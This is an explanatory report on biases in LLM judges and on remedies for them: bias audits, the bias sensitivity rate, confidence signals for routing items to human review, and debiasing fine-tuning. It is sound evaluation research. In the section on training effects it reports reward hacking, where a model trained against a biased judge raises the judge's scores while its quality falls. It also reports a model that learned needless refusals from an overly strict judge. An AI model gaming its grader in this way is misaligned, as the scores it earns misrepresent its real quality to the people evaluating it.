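# Reducing bias in LLM judges with human review and debiasing fine-tuning

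## LLM judges, their biases, and two ways to reduce them

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Developers use LLM judges when no program can check the answer, as with a summary, a piece of advice or a short story. The older options were human raters, who are slow and expensive, and metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM judge as a way to combine the speed of a metric with something like a human rater's close reading.

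LLM judges also have judgment biases, which are systematic reactions to features unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length or its place in the prompt. To reduce the effect of these biases, evaluators can have people decide some of the cases or fine-tune the judge (train it further) on data that targets its biases.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two biases with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. One answer gives only the correct result. The other reads, "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A judge with a length bias picks the wrong answer because it is longer and sounds as if some work went into it. A judge with a formatting bias also picks the false claim when it is in bold under the heading "Analysis Summary". *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses 500 similar pairs of answers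 to mathematics problems, in which the wrong answer has typeset equations and step headers and the correct one is plain text.

### Kinds of judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two main formats for judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-output scoring, it sees one answer and grades it, often from 1 to 10. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and they may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model. The format also limits which biases can occur, since a judge that sees one answer at a time cannot prefer the one it saw first.

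Judges also differ in their output. Generative judges write text, usually a short explanation followed by a verdict, while discriminative judges return only a number for each answer. Most discriminative judges are reward models, which produce the score that another model is trained to increase. A newer type, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed option, such as "A" or "B". In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models and found them more biased than current generative judges but far cheaper (the median generative judge cost 37 times as much).

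### Bias and error

A judge can be wrong without being biased, and the two failures need different repairs. Zhou and colleagues give the distinction a formal shape. Let *I* be the instruction the answers respond to, *R*ᵢ the answers, and *C* the context, meaning whatever else surrounds them in the judge's prompt. Let *Q*(*I*, *R*ᵢ) be how well answer *R*ᵢ does the task. An ideal verdict *J* depends on task quality alone:

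$$J(I, \{R_i\}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

Answers also have features that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone or layout. Call these *Z*ᵢ. The verdict of a real judge can depend on them, and on the context as well:

$$J(I, \{R_i\}, C) = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

A judge is biased if changing *Z* or *C* systematically changes its verdicts while *Q* stays fixed. A judge makes a judgment error when it fails to estimate *Q* correctly because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. An example is approving an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7, when no feature of style or context influenced the verdict. Some earlier benchmarks counted such errors as biases, which makes weak judges look biased.

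Reward models that are similarly accurate on ordinary pairs can differ in how easily irrelevant features mislead them. Zhou and colleagues compared two models that were each right on about 83% of ordinary pairs. When irrelevant features favoured the worse answer, one model misjudged 11% of the pairs it had previously got right, and the other misjudged 23%. The share of correct verdicts lost this way is called the bias sensitivity rate (BSR).

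But the boundary is less clear than the formulas suggest. Zheng and colleagues found elementary mathematics problems that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but misjudged when the candidates included a wrong solution. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand. These errors don't fit either definition well, because GPT-4 could solve the problems but something in the prompt interfered with its judgment.

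It can also be hard to say whether a feature is irrelevant. Headings and lists, for example, help some readers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and lists) and one in plain prose. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough that readability probably doesn't explain it.

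### The main biases

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected twelve biases in a test suite called CALM, and Zhou and colleagues later assembled a partly different set of twelve. The eight biases below matter most for the rest of this report.

| Bias | What sways the verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The order in which the answers appear | *C* |
| Length (or verbosity) | Extra words that add no quality | *Z* |
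| Formatting | Headings, bold type, lists, typeset equations | *Z* |
| Authority | Citations and references, even invented ones | *Z* |
| Assertiveness | Confident wording, such as "undoubtedly" | *Z* |
| Sentiment | Emotional tone, whether cheerful or angry | *Z* |
| Bandwagon | A remark that most people prefer one answer | *C* |
| Self-preference | The judge's own authorship of an answer | *Z* |

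*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This preference is a bias only when it exceeds what quality justifies, because a strong model may write better answers than its rivals. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, but the researchers had too little data to call either a bias.

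Newer judges often penalize the features that judges are usually said to reward. Lukassen and colleagues ran CALM's tests on five LLM judges from 2026 and found that all five penalized the better answer when it was padded. Invented citations also counted against an answer, though some were implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what repeating the prompt would change, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models. Sentiment affected the newer judges no less than the older ones.

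In Soumik's tests of five judges, mostly from 2025, the pattern of bias varied considerably by model. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the answer with the feature, four of them scored between 0.40 and 0.76 for markdown, and none scored above 0.04 for position. For length, the scores ran from 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, which favored long answers, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored short ones. Some other judges still have position bias. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, moving the worse answer into first place overturned 46% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. An evaluator therefore has to measure biases on the judge in use rather than rely on a list.

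### What a biased judge does to rankings and training

When LLM judges rank models, a bias can decide the ranking. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won on 66 of the questions when its answers were shown second, but on only 2 when the same answers were shown first.

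A judge's biases matter more when its scores serve as a training reward, because the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first. As training went on, the scores from the training judge kept rising while those from a stronger reference judge began to fall. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model earns higher scores from its grader while getting worse at the task.

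In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a trained model carries over to questions it has never seen. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When the grader rewarded long answers, the models also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's bias against a whole kind of question carried over too. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The model trained with that judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had previously known. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal, so the usual monitoring would have missed the loss.

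### Early results and early calls for human help

The standard argument for replacing human raters with LLM judges is that they agree with humans over 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other. This argument rests largely on one result from 2023. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and collected about 3,000 votes on models' answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

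That figure covers only clear-cut votes. It excludes ties and every pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, so it omits the cases that showed position bias. When those votes are included and counted as ties, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. GPT-4 still does as well as a person by this measure, but people agree with each other much less than the headline number implies, which matters for any plan to use human judgments to correct LLM judges. The same paper described position bias, verbosity bias and self-enhancement bias (its name for self-preference).

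Wang and colleagues proposed human review in the same year. They had GPT-4 judge each of their 80 pairs several times in both orders, and sent the 20% whose verdicts varied most to human annotators. Agreement with the majority of three annotators rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the 71.7% that a single annotator reached on average. This comparison overstates the method's accuracy, because the reviewed pairs took the annotators' majority verdict, which was also the answer key, and so were always scored as correct. The experiment does show that the selection worked, since GPT-4 had misjudged nine of the sixteen pairs selected.

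Few researchers followed this up at first. In *From Generation to Judgment*, a broad survey of the field, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) called for humans and models to judge together and cited three works that had tried something similar. They suggested that the model judge could select a small set of items, such as the difficult ones, for people to evaluate.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the judge to supplement human evaluation, not replace it. The model rates every item, people rate a sample, and a statistical estimate combines the two sets of ratings. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who review a model's proposed verdict under time pressure tend to approve it. It proposes having people either label items without seeing the model's scores or write the criteria that the model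 then applies.

### What each remedy can change

Human review replaces the judge's verdicts on individual items. It can correct both bias and other errors, because a reviewer who knows the square root of 36 will overrule a wrong verdict whatever caused it. Items that people don't review keep the judge's verdict, including any bias. Reviewers are also imperfect. Wang and colleagues' three annotators, all AI researchers, each agreed with the majority verdict of the three on only 69% to 76% of items.

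Fine-tuning changes how the judge behaves on every item, including those no person reviews. In terms of the formulas above, debiasing tries to remove *Z* and *C* from the verdict. It does not by itself supply missing knowledge, so a judge that can't check a square root may still approve a wrong one even when it is no longer swayed by bold headings.

Two training methods recur in this work. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to reproduce example judgments from people or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning has the judge produce its own judgments and rewards the correct ones.

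Fine-tuning a model on ordinary judging data does not seem to make it less biased. Zhou and colleagues tested four open judges of 7 to 13 billion parameters whose developers had fine-tuned them for evaluation. Irrelevant features overturned between 24% and 42% of their correct verdicts. The figures were 27% and 22% for two general-purpose models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that were only prompted to judge. The models differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of fine-tuning. To reduce bias, the training has to contain a debiasing signal, meaning examples or a reward that mark a verdict as wrong when it follows an irrelevant feature.

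## Measuring a judge's bias before trying to reduce it

Before using human review or debiasing fine-tuning, an evaluator needs to know which features sway the judge in use and to have a baseline to compare with after any training. In the basic test, the evaluator changes one irrelevant feature in a pair of answers and records whether the verdict changes. Small design choices have large effects on the result and account for much of the disagreement among recent audits.

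### The audit procedure

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to compare judges, and it is a good model for an audit. For each of twelve biases, they started with 500 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset that records which answer people preferred. For every bias except length, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not distort the results.

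The next step is to add the feature. For seven of the biases, including length, formatting and authority, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one while keeping the content as close to the original as possible. The other five tests involve no rewriting. For bandwagon bias, the prompt includes a sentence saying that most people prefer the worse answer. For position bias, the worse answer moves from second place to first. Another test puts the words "wait, wait, wait" between the two answers, so that the second looks like a correction of the first. For gender and race, the better answer opens with a statement such as "I am a woman".

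The auditor then has to check that the worse answer is still worse, because a rewrite can improve it by accident. This happened when Zhou and colleagues prepared similar pairs for training. A user had written "I want to argue with you", and the rewrite that added headings to the weaker reply turned it into a useful guide to debating, making it better than the other reply.

To catch such cases in the benchmark, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each pair again after the rewriting or the identity statement, and kept the pair only if the model agreed with the original human preference. This check removed about a third of the 4,500 pairs it covered. Including the tests that needed no check, the benchmark kept 4,504 items, between 291 and 500 for each bias. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the rewritten pairs and found the feature present in 95 and the original quality ranking unchanged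 in 97.

A remaining weakness is that the filtering model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is itself an LLM judge. If a feature biases Gemini's judgment, the filter removes the pair, just as it does when the quality has really changed. The benchmark may lack some of the most misleading pairs as a result, and may understate the bias of judges that resemble Gemini.

A strong result can be hard to interpret if people haven't checked it. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites in an emotional tone flipped almost every judge's verdict, while others flipped almost none. Differences between items accounted for 90% of the variation in the LLM judges' flips. The study's pairs, taken from CALM, differ mainly in clarity. An emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, so part of the apparent sentiment bias could be a fair reaction to worse writing.

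### From changed verdicts to a rate

The last step is to run the judge on the original and altered pairs and compare. Let $y_i$ be the answer that people preferred in pair *i*, and let $\hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}}$ be the judge's choices before and after the change. The bias sensitivity rate is:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\text{bias}} \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : \hat{y}_i^{\text{orig}} = y_i\}}$$

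The denominator includes only verdicts that were initially correct. This keeps most judgment errors out of the figure, because a pair the judge already got wrong can't raise it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly, and 384 of those verdicts turned wrong, so its BSR is 384/3,777, or 10.2%. But 291 of its 727 wrong verdicts turned right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a strong bias, lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

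Some of the verdict changes in both directions are due to instability, since a judge that rates two answers nearly equal may change its verdict after any change to the prompt. Others may come from the opposite bias. For example, a judge that is biased against citations will switch from the worse answer to the better one when a citation is added to the worse answer, which makes the verdict correct for a bad reason. BSR cannot separate these causes, so an audit should report the number of changes in each direction.

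Zhou and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which asks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. With *b* verdicts turning wrong and *c* turning right, the statistic is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The formula gives 12.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 778 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so both show a significant shift, though the sizes are very different. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 288 and 243, which gives 3.6. This is just short of significance, even though the model's BSR of 11.4% is slightly higher than Claude's.

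Lukassen and colleagues measure instability by sending every original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the feature appears, and call the difference the excess. This correction matters for some current models. On pairs drawn from a wide range of user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each changed about 9% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 2%. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval of the excess lies above 5 percentage points.

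Lukassen and colleagues also put the feature being tested on the better answer as well as on the worse one, which is worth copying. In JudgeBiasBench, features such as padding and citations appear only on the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes them looks robust. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%. When they added one to the better answer, it fell to 41%.

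They also compared notes that gave an answer's author an identity such as "refugee" with a neutral control, "software engineer", which changed as many of the typed decision models' verdicts as the others did. JudgeBiasBench has no such control. One of its reward models lost 55% of its correct verdicts when the better answer opened with a statement about race, but without a neutral statement for comparison, we can't tell how much of that effect came from the mention of race and how much from the odd opening sentence.

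A small audit measures bias imprecisely. If 25 of 250 correct verdicts turn wrong, BSR is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 14%. With 5 of 50, BSR is still 10%, but the interval widens to about 4% to 21%. To detect an improvement after training, an evaluator needs a few hundred pairs for each bias.

### How biased existing judges are

Zhou and colleagues tested eighteen judges, most of them released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives a selection.

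| Judge | Type | Accuracy on original pairs | BSR | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| o4-mini | General model | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned judge | 75.2% | 23.9% | 816 | 168 |
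| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned judge | 65.6% | 38.5% | 1,149 | 201 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Fine-tuned judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

*The overall BSR is an average over the biases, weighted by the number of items, so it can differ slightly from the rate computed from the pooled counts.*

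Two of the older fine-tuned judges, Prometheus and Auto-J, had the highest rates, about four times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Accuracy on clean data is some indication of a generative judge's robustness, since all four generative judges with an accuracy above 80% had a BSR below 13%. It is little help in predicting the robustness of reward models, because all seven were 79% to 83% accurate but their BSR ranged from 11% to 27%.

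High agreement with people can also hide a judge's bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both matched about 83% of the clear-cut human votes, but Pro had almost no position bias while Flash had the second-largest of all 21 judges.

An overall rate also doesn't show which features bias the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 22% of its correct verdicts to formatting but under 2% to concreteness, meaning needless numbers and technical terms. o4-mini lost 14% to formatting and 31% to length. Someone choosing between these two judges, or deciding what to put into the training data, would want the separate figures.

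The audit by Lukassen and colleagues is the most informative for models from late 2026. Averaged over its tests, the five LLM judges from 2026 changed 8.6 to 11.3 verdicts per 100 beyond what chance would explain. GPT-6.1 Sol changed the most, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 9.3. GPT-4o, released in 2024, changed 8.7. The newer judges are less biased by position, but they mark down padding and citations, which offsets that improvement. On questions with a definite answer, the added features lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77%.

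### Formatting

In Soumik's study, published in April 2026 from tests run a year earlier, the scores for formatting (up to 0.76) and position (at most 0.04) both come from pairs that deserve a tie. Each score is a simple difference:

$$b = P(\text{judge picks the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge picks the other})$$

In the formatting test, each judge evaluated 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, then evaluated them again with the two versions swapped. Averaging the two runs removes any effect of position.

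The preference for markdown was strongest on technical questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version of every mathematics answer, but scored only 0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. This pattern could be bias, but it could also be reasonable, because lists and headings help more in a worked solution than in a story.

Soumik's comparison with human readers only partly resolves the question. The readers chose markdown much less often than four of the five judges did, but the two annotators, one of them Soumik, agreed on just 53% of the 30 pairs, hardly more than chance. They showed no firm preference for a judge to match. Even so, a judge that picks markdown 97% of the time shows a strong preference where the readers were split. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, picked markdown 53% of the time, much like the readers.

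JudgeBiasBench supports the finding with a different method. Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often than any other feature, and more than twice as often as position.

### Why audits disagree about position bias

Soumik's near-zero score for position comes from an easy test. Each judge compared two copies of the same answer and could declare a tie, so it only had to detect that they were identical. With 50 pairs, a score of 0.04 is a net difference of two verdicts.

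The same judges were less consistent on real answers. In another part of the study, Soumik had them compare 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 percentage points over a single run, depending on the judge. Some of those changes may be due to chance, but order clearly still affected some verdicts.

Norman and colleagues also used real MT-Bench answers. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004 and GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges Soumik had found nearly free of position bias, scored 0.125, which equals 0.25 on Soumik's scale if ties are ignored. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that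 have it, so GPT-5.4 and some others may do better in normal use.

Judges tend to show more position effects on harder comparisons. In the same audit, the median judge changed its verdict when the answers switched order on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

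The effect is largest when the answers are nearly equal and the judge has to pick one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, all cut to about the same length. When they couldn't declare a tie, the judges picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs.

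The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. An evaluator who changes the prompt template may therefore reverse a position bias without noticing.

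Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell the answers apart. The evidence for this is indirect, because the pairs whose verdicts flipped were barely more similar in wording or structure than the pairs whose verdicts didn't. Adding a tie option did not solve the problem by itself. GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 13% of pairs instead of 27%, but on another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

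Clear differences in quality don't remove position effects either, at least in weaker judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, where one answer is objectively better and the other has superficial appeal. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% from four MiniMax models. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges). The two measures overlap, though, because a judge that changes its verdict on a pair with one right answer must be wrong in one of the orders.

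Audits also measure position bias in different ways. Norman and colleagues report a net score, so flips toward the first slot cancel flips toward the second. GPT-4o-mini had a modest net bias of 0.047 but changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs. JudgeBiasBench can only detect a preference for the first slot, because its position test always starts with the better answer there. A judge that favours the second slot, as several did in Zarei and colleagues' tests, would get more verdicts right after the swap and so look robust.

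In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show why a single order is not enough. In their model, a judge's preference between answers A and B depends on θ, how much it favours A itself, and β, how much it favours whatever comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B in the two orders are:

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

If the judge sees the two answers in only one order, θ and β appear only as a sum, and no amount of data can separate them. With both orders, β = (ℓ_AB − ℓ_BA)/4 and θ = (ℓ_AB + ℓ_BA)/4. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so β is 0.45 and θ is 0.65. Without the position bias, this judge would pick A about 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices can't show how often two answers are truly equal, which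 is a reason to allow ties.

Repeating a prompt in the same order doesn't test for position bias, because a biased judge can make the same mistake every time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' audit, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias.

### Length

Results for length conflict in a similar way. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers, for all 21 judges. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001, although it had scored 0.44 for length in Soumik's tests.

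The difference probably comes from the answer pairs each study used. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, where length varies along with content. On such pairs, a judge that rewards length on some questions and penalizes it on others can have a measured bias near zero. Soumik took a short answer of about 64 words and had a model lengthen it to about 178 without adding new facts. This isolates the judge's reaction to padding, which is closer to what debiasing tries to change. Yang and colleagues also added padding, a fixed and harmless piece of text, and measured a bias of 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

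Even small differences in length can accompany large differences in verdicts. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. Afterwards, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original wins may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article, but the study had no human ratings to check this.

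## Choosing which cases humans should review

People can review only a small share of an LLM judge's verdicts, so evaluators need a way to choose which ones. Most methods estimate the judge's confidence in each verdict and send the least certain ones to reviewers. This works well for close calls, but it misses wrong verdicts that a biased judge gives with high confidence.

Researchers evaluate confidence signals with two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. ECE groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. A group with 90% mean confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 0.20. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal with an AUROC of 0.5 separates correct verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance.

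AUROC matters more than ECE for choosing cases. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to state its confidence on pairs from RewardBench, a public set of answers with known preferences. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.059, the best of the four confidence measures they compared on that model, but an AUROC of 0.485. The judge's average confidence was about right, but it was no more confident in its correct verdicts than in its wrong ones.

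### Stated confidence and the probability of the verdict

Asking the judge how confident it is requires no special access, but it works badly. Badshah and colleagues tested this with four open models on three benchmarks, and the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations, which is no better than chance.

The probability that the model assigns to its verdict is more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80 in the same tests. An evaluator can use it only if the model's provider makes the probabilities available and the judge doesn't reason first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability between the two answers in a RewardBench pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it wrote an explanation first.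 Once the model has written an argument for answer A, it gives A nearly all the probability, which leaves little uncertainty to use in choosing cases for review.

Typed decision models avoid this problem because they return probabilities without writing any text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra, which had to write out its probabilities. On preference pairs, 12% to 21% of Jev's errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6's. If people reviewed only judgments with confidence below 0.9, they would see most of Jev's errors but could miss up to 41% of GPT-6's.

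### Simulated annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, took a different approach. When people evaluate text, researchers usually ask several of them and check how far they agree. Simulated annotators imitate this with a single model:

1. Take five people who have compared answers before, and collect five of each person's past choices.
2. Put one person's five examples into the judge's prompt, add the new pair, and record the probability the judge gives each answer.
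3. Do the same with the examples from each of the other four people.
4. Average the five probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

In symbols, with *N* simulated annotators and *E*ⱼ the examples from person *j*, the confidence in a pair *x* is:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

Suppose the five runs assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 to answer A. The average is 0.63, so the judge picks A with low confidence, although a single run might have returned 0.95.

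The results below are for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences.

| Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 |
| Simulated annotators, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Simulated annotators, individuals' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 |

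The gain was larger for weak judges. For Mistral-7B, ECE fell from 0.374 with the verdict's probability to 0.075.

In the row with random labels, Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs but assigned the preferences by coin flip, and surprisingly this still produced about 85% of the improvement in ECE. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking the judge the same question five times with different examples, and only a little from imitating real people's preferences. Evaluators who have no record of who labelled what should still get most of the benefit. The method requires five calls to the judge per item.

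### Disagreement between answer orders

Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, takes less compute and also exposes position bias. The simplest rule is to send any pair on which the two verdicts differ to human review. Agreement between the verdicts is a crude confidence signal because it has only two values. In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, it never ranked errors better than the probability the judge assigned to its verdict in a single order.

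Their own score, bidirectional preference entropy, keeps the probabilities. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge prefers answer A when A comes first, and *p*₂ the probability that it prefers A when A comes second. The score *s* is the entropy of their average:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}, \qquad s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right]$$

The score runs from 0, when the judge is certain, to 0.693, when the average probability is 0.5. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.95 in both orders scores 0.20. The judge from the earlier example, which picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second, has an average of 0.75 and scores 0.56. If the evaluator had used only the first order, the score would have been 0.33 and the pair might not have been reviewed.

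The table compares five signals for one judge, Qwen2.5-14B, on MT-Bench.

| Signal | Calls per item | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Probability of the verdict | 1 | 0.234 | 0.704 |
| Agreement between orders | 2 | 0.204 | 0.679 |
| Simulated annotators | 5 | 0.182 | 0.600 |
| Bidirectional preference entropy | 2 | 0.174 | 0.777 |

This example favors the entropy score. The score had a higher AUROC than the verdict's probability in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but for Llama-3.1-70B the margin was at most 0.009. The comparison with simulated annotators is also not quite fair, because Badshah and colleagues counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, as Jung and colleagues had done.

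A more important limitation of the score for this report is that swapping the answers cancels only the effects of their order. A judge that favours the longer answer does so in both orders, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree and the score stays low.

### Disagreement between judges

A second judge with different biases could catch such a case. An evaluator would then send people the items on which the judges disagree. How well this works depends on whether the judges make different mistakes, and they mostly make the same ones.

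In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled the same items, and their errors were so correlated that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. So when the judges were all right or all wrong, they were wrong 15% of the time, and sending only disagreements to human review would miss most of those errors.

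A model that Yang and colleagues use for juries of judges shows how much correlation costs. Each judge is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. The chance *q* that a judge gets a particular item right varies from item to item:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps, (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about the level among the nine judges, all three are wrong on 6.8%. In that case, when one judge is wrong, the other two are also wrong about a third of the time, so no judge dissents.

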